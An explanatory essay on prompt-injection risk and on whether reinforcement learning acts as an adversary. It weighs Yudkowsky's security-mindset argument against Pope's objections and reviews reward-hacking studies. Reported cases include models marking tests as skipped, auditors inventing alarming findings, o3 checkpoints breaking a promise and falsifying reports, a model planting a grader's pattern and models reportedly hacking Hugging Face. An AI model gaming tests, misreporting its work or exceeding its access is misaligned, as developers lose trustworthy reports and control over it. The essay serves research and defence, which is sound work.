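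OpenAI expects more from training, but it has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI considers firm guarantees "challenging" but is optimistic that finding attacks and responding quickly can greatly reduce the risk. In 2026 OpenAI wrote that it expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human, but that such a model may not always be feasible or affordable.

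The case for training is stronger than the record of failed defences suggests, because fixed rules leave many attacks for the model to resist. CaMeL can't stop the meeting notes from pointing to the wrong document, or a fake cookie notice from getting a click. A quarantined model that is harder to fool would help with both. Better models also seem to lose less performance under fixed rules, as the two strongest did on AssetOpsBench.

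Even if an agent resisted deception as well as a human does, that would not justify giving it a human's permissions. An attacker can practice in private until they find a prompt injection that fools a model, then try the same words on every agent that uses it, whereas someone who cons one employee has to start again with the next, who may react differently.

David C advises that a language model may not suit a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk. By that standard, an assistant that only drafts replies for its owner to check can probably read strangers' email. An assistant that also pays invoices needs limits that the email can't change, such as a fixed list of suppliers and a maximum payment.

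## Whether the model's own optimisation should be treated as an adversary

A fixed payment limit protects an assistant's owner from outsiders who try to deceive the assistant. Some researchers in AI *alignment*, the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, think developers need similar protection from their own training process.

The concern is mainly with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times, a *grader* scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is usually a program or another model, and it only approximates what the developers want. If a worthless answer scores well, training may teach the model to give it, although nobody intended any harm.

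People who call this process an adversary often conflate three claims: that training pressure exposes flaws as an attacker would, that the trained model has aims of its own, and that developers can realistically build for the worst case. One can accept any of these and reject the other two.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the case for treating a model's own optimisation as an adversary. He starts from the point that an attacker can find faults too rare to turn up by chance. If 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible one-kilobyte inputs make a program misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not find one before the end of the universe.

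Yudkowsky then argues that the danger comes from optimisation, not from the adversary as such. Any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined. A strong enough search therefore turns Murphy's computer into Satan's, even without a human attacker.

He concludes that designers shouldn't rely on imagining failures and blocking them one at a time, a habit he calls *ordinary paranoia*. An ordinary paranoid who worries about thieves reading the password file encrypts it and hides the key, then perhaps encrypts that key and hides another. But a thief who finds a way to read the disk directly may get every key at once, so extra keys add little protection. It is better to store only a *one-way hash* of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can't unscramble. The computer checks a guess by scrambling it the same way and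 comparing the results. The defender no longer has to assume that nobody will read the file.

Companies used to send automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, because they assumed replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain, much as attackers register invented package names, and began to receive bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. A clever engineer might have foreseen this, but any engineer who refused to use a domain the company didn't control would have prevented it without needing to foresee it.

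Yudkowsky wants people to write down the factual assumptions their confidence depends on. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" and "no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses". Fifty bits means about 10^15 equally likely passwords, so a trillion guesses have roughly a one in 1,100 chance of finding a given one. The limit on guesses also needs to be justified. If the system allows one guess per second on each connection, an attacker who keeps 300,000 connections open for a month can make about 800 billion guesses.

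For AI, Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded. If a system is harmless only because it hasn't found a way to do damage, its safety depends on its weakness. He would like to say instead that training can reach only networks with some property P, and that no network with P would work out how to kill its programmers, though he admits that even this statement needs more work. The analogy with computer security is weakest here, because engineers can measure a password's entropy, but nobody knows what P is or how to check that training reaches only networks that have it.

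### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) responds to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope, an alignment researcher, doubts that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to alignment, because he thinks machine learning is fundamentally different from security. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a transformer usually does little damage, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. Making a model larger often makes it more robust, which is rarely true of ordinary software.

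Pope also argues that most training problems have no opponent, so habits people learn from fighting opponents can mislead them. A researcher with those habits might reject a useful training method because they can imagine a way for it to fail, even if it rarely fails that way.

Pope gives a more mechanical account than Yudkowsky of how unwanted behaviour arises. Yudkowsky compares a badly trained AI to people, who evolved to seek nutritious food and ended up loving ice cream. Pope replies that a person's taste for ice cream grows only if they eat ice cream and find it rewarding. Developers could likewise prevent a bad habit in an AI by not rewarding it, though Pope grants that this isn't easy, since reward functions are often learned from data and nobody knows exactly what they reward.

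The facts about layers and size are a good reason to distrust loose analogies, but they mostly concern random or well-meant changes. A system can do well on typical inputs and still fail when someone chooses a change to make it fail, as the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier does.

A stronger objection is that there is no opponent. Yudkowsky would reply that his argument needs only a process that selects for the flaw, not an opponent. Whether reinforcement learning is such a process is an empirical question, and security researchers have a good custom of settling such questions by asking for a working exploit.

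### Flaws that training finds

Suppose that a coding model earns its reward when the tests report no failures:

```python
result = run_tests("tests.py")
reward = 1 if result.failures == 0 else 0
```

If the model can edit the test file, it can mark every test as "skip". A skipped test doesn't fail, so the reward is 1 even if the program doesn't work.

Suppose the model uses this trick once in a million attempts. A developer who reads 1,000 attempts has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. In 10 million training attempts, it will happen about ten times and receive the full reward each time. If each round of training then doubles the odds of the trick relative to legitimate solutions, 20 rounds will take it from one in a million to about even, and ten more will take it to 99.9%. Real training is less regular, but it can amplify a rare flaw in the same way.

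However, training can't reward a trick that the model never tries, because, as *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out, a model's exploration determines which behaviour the reward function evaluates. In the example, a run of only 100,000 attempts would have less than a 10% chance of including the trick. This supports Pope's mechanical account and distinguishes training from an attacker, who can work out a flaw that nobody has ever stumbled on. The difference shrinks as models become better at reasoning, because they can work out tricks too.

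Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a working exploit of this kind. They wanted to train Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it according to how concerning its findings were, then tried a yes-or-no reward on models in which they had planted a behaviour. Training exploited both rewards. The auditor learned to invent alarming findings, or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Average scores would have been misleading, since a rising reward could mean the auditor was getting better at its job or better at inventing problems.

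*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects more cases. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that models trained on coding tasks sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they intended to cheat. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The exploits occurred during an evaluation, so they don't prove that training had rewarded the same trick, but they show a capable model attacking test code as a human intruder might.

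These cases support the claim that optimisation pressure acts like an adversary, with one qualification. Let U(y) be how good an output y really is, and Û(y) the score the grader gives it.

- An attacker looks for a y that makes U(y) as low as possible.
- Training favours a y that makes Û(y) as high as possible.

Optimisation acts like an adversary seeking the most harmful output only where the grader gives high scores to harmful outputs. Training reinforces whatever failures earn a reward, but not a disastrous failure that earns nothing. Worst-case error can therefore greatly overstate the failures that training will produce. The appropriate threat model is a more limited adversary that seeks only a high score, can take only the actions available in the training environment, and knows only what the model can learn about the grader.

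### Whether models pursue the reward

None of this means that a model wants a high score. Pope argues that a system trained to predict text doesn't look for ways to make prediction easier, much as people see without organising their lives around seeing well. A model that skips tests might likewise have only learned a habit of skipping them.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes *reward-hacking* (earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend) from *reward-seeking* (reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it). A model can do either without the other.

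| Example | Reward-hacking | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| A boat in a racing game circles to collect points and never finishes | Yes | No |
| A coding model would fake the test results, but expects the grader to notice | No | Yes |
| A coding model fakes the results because it expects to get away with it | Yes | Yes |
| A coding model solves the task without considering the score | No | No |

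The second and fourth models may produce the same program, and then no test of that program can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires finding out what each would have done if it had believed something different about the grader. Like noninterference, this involves comparing two runs.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, built an experiment to make that comparison.

1. Make two copies of a model.
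2. Train one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader prefers one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
3. Train the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

If R(G_f, D_¬f) is the rate of behaviour f when the grader wants f and the developer doesn't, and R(G_¬f, D_f) is the rate when the preferences are swapped, the gap is

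R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents have to describe preferences that conflict, because a model that learns only what the grader prefers may infer that the users prefer it too, and do it for the users' sake.

The researchers first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They then applied the method to *checkpoints* (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training.

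In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish the job without it. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing, leadership to want honesty | Grader said to reward honesty, leadership to want finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
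| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behaviour changed a great deal after it saw documents saying that the grader favoured honesty. Documents saying that the grader favoured finishing the job changed little, because the checkpoint had already broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents. The results were similar in a task that tempted the model to falsify a report.

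Højmark and colleagues also used harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. However, the growth was clear on only two of the four sets they examined most closely, and mixed on the other two.

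They also tested models trained in reward-hacking. This training raised the average gap on one style choice from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The design is clever, and the jump from 16 to 78 points is hard to dismiss. But the method depends on implanting false beliefs, which may have side effects. The documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises whichever preference they attributed to the grader, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. The checkpoints also weren't the model OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect didn't appear when the experiment was tried on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but Meinke,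 a co-author of the o3 study, seems to go too far in writing that models now "pretty convergently" become reward-seekers.

Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from another model's internals that doesn't depend on invented documents. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 internally represents the grader during training, and suppressing that representation changes the model's behaviour and lowers its reward.

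### Why varied training may not help

The usual way to stop a model from learning a bad shortcut is to train it on more varied tasks, so that the shortcut no longer raises its reward. This may not prevent reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps the model score well on every task.

Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, a trick for that task and a general habit of working out what the grader scores highly can each be rewarded 10,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can be rewarded at most ten times, while the general habit can still be rewarded 10,000 times.

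*Physics of RL* reaches this conclusion with a toy mathematical model in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very unlikely at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, replaces the toy model with *trait selection decomposition*, a general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. They checked the framework on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. The prediction covers the direction of this pressure but not its strength, and the Olmo result suggests that the pressure may be too weak to matter in a given run.

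If the prediction is correct, it is a problem for Pope's remedy. Developers can stop rewarding a bad action once they know about it, but a reward-seeker that behaves well because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour takes no bad action that they could stop rewarding.

It still doesn't follow that models have aims in the sense that people do. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a measure that doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses the word "motivations" for features inside a model that shape its behaviour across many situations, without implying that the model feels desires. The o3 results are evidence for an aim in this weaker sense.

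Even a thin aim matters for security, because it can produce behaviour that training never rewarded. Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and attributes it to the pursuit of a high score. No grader had rewarded that break-in during training. A tendency to look for whatever raises the score might lead a model to break in, whereas a habit of skipping tests probably would not.

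### What a worst-case standard would cost

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a philanthropist asks a security professional to be reasonable about how much security to demand, and the professional replies that the philanthropist is really negotiating with Murphy's Law. That fairly answers someone who hopes that flaws will go away, but it doesn't show that anyone can afford to remove them all. Security engineers usually weigh the cost of protection against the likely loss.

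Some worst-case protection takes little effort. In one of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model found that a file called `grader.py` in its working environment checked for a certain pattern, and it put that pattern into unrelated code. Keeping the file where the model can't read it means developers don't have to assume that the model won't look, much as hashing passwords means they don't have to assume that nobody will read the password file.

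A grader that judges whether an essay is good or an investigation is thorough is much harder to secure, because there is no complete specification to check it against. Proving the seL4 kernel correct took years of work, even though its developers could write down what it was supposed to do.

After both of their rewards failed, Rosu and Wang had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and they made half of the training cases models with nothing hidden in them. The small auditor then scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms. Nobody has shown that the new reward can't be exploited, but Pope could reasonably cite this as ordinary engineering, in which the researchers saw a method fail, changed it and got a useful tool.

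Yudkowsky could reply that they could fix the rewards because they noticed the fabricated findings and the findings did no lasting damage. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, his sequel to the first dialogue, distinguishes simple systems, whose builders can copy established defences, from systems so new that their builders have to invent their own. Trial and error is a sensible way to develop an auditor whose mistakes people can check, but a poor way to develop a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible. A high cost may be a reason not to build such a system yet.

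For systems between these extremes, developers can treat a reward function like any other defence and attack it before they rely on it. They can train a disposable model against the reward, read its highest-scoring outputs, and look for ones that no person would want. Rosu and Wang's failed attempts served this purpose by accident. Even if this test reveals no flaws, a more capable model may find one that the disposable model missed.
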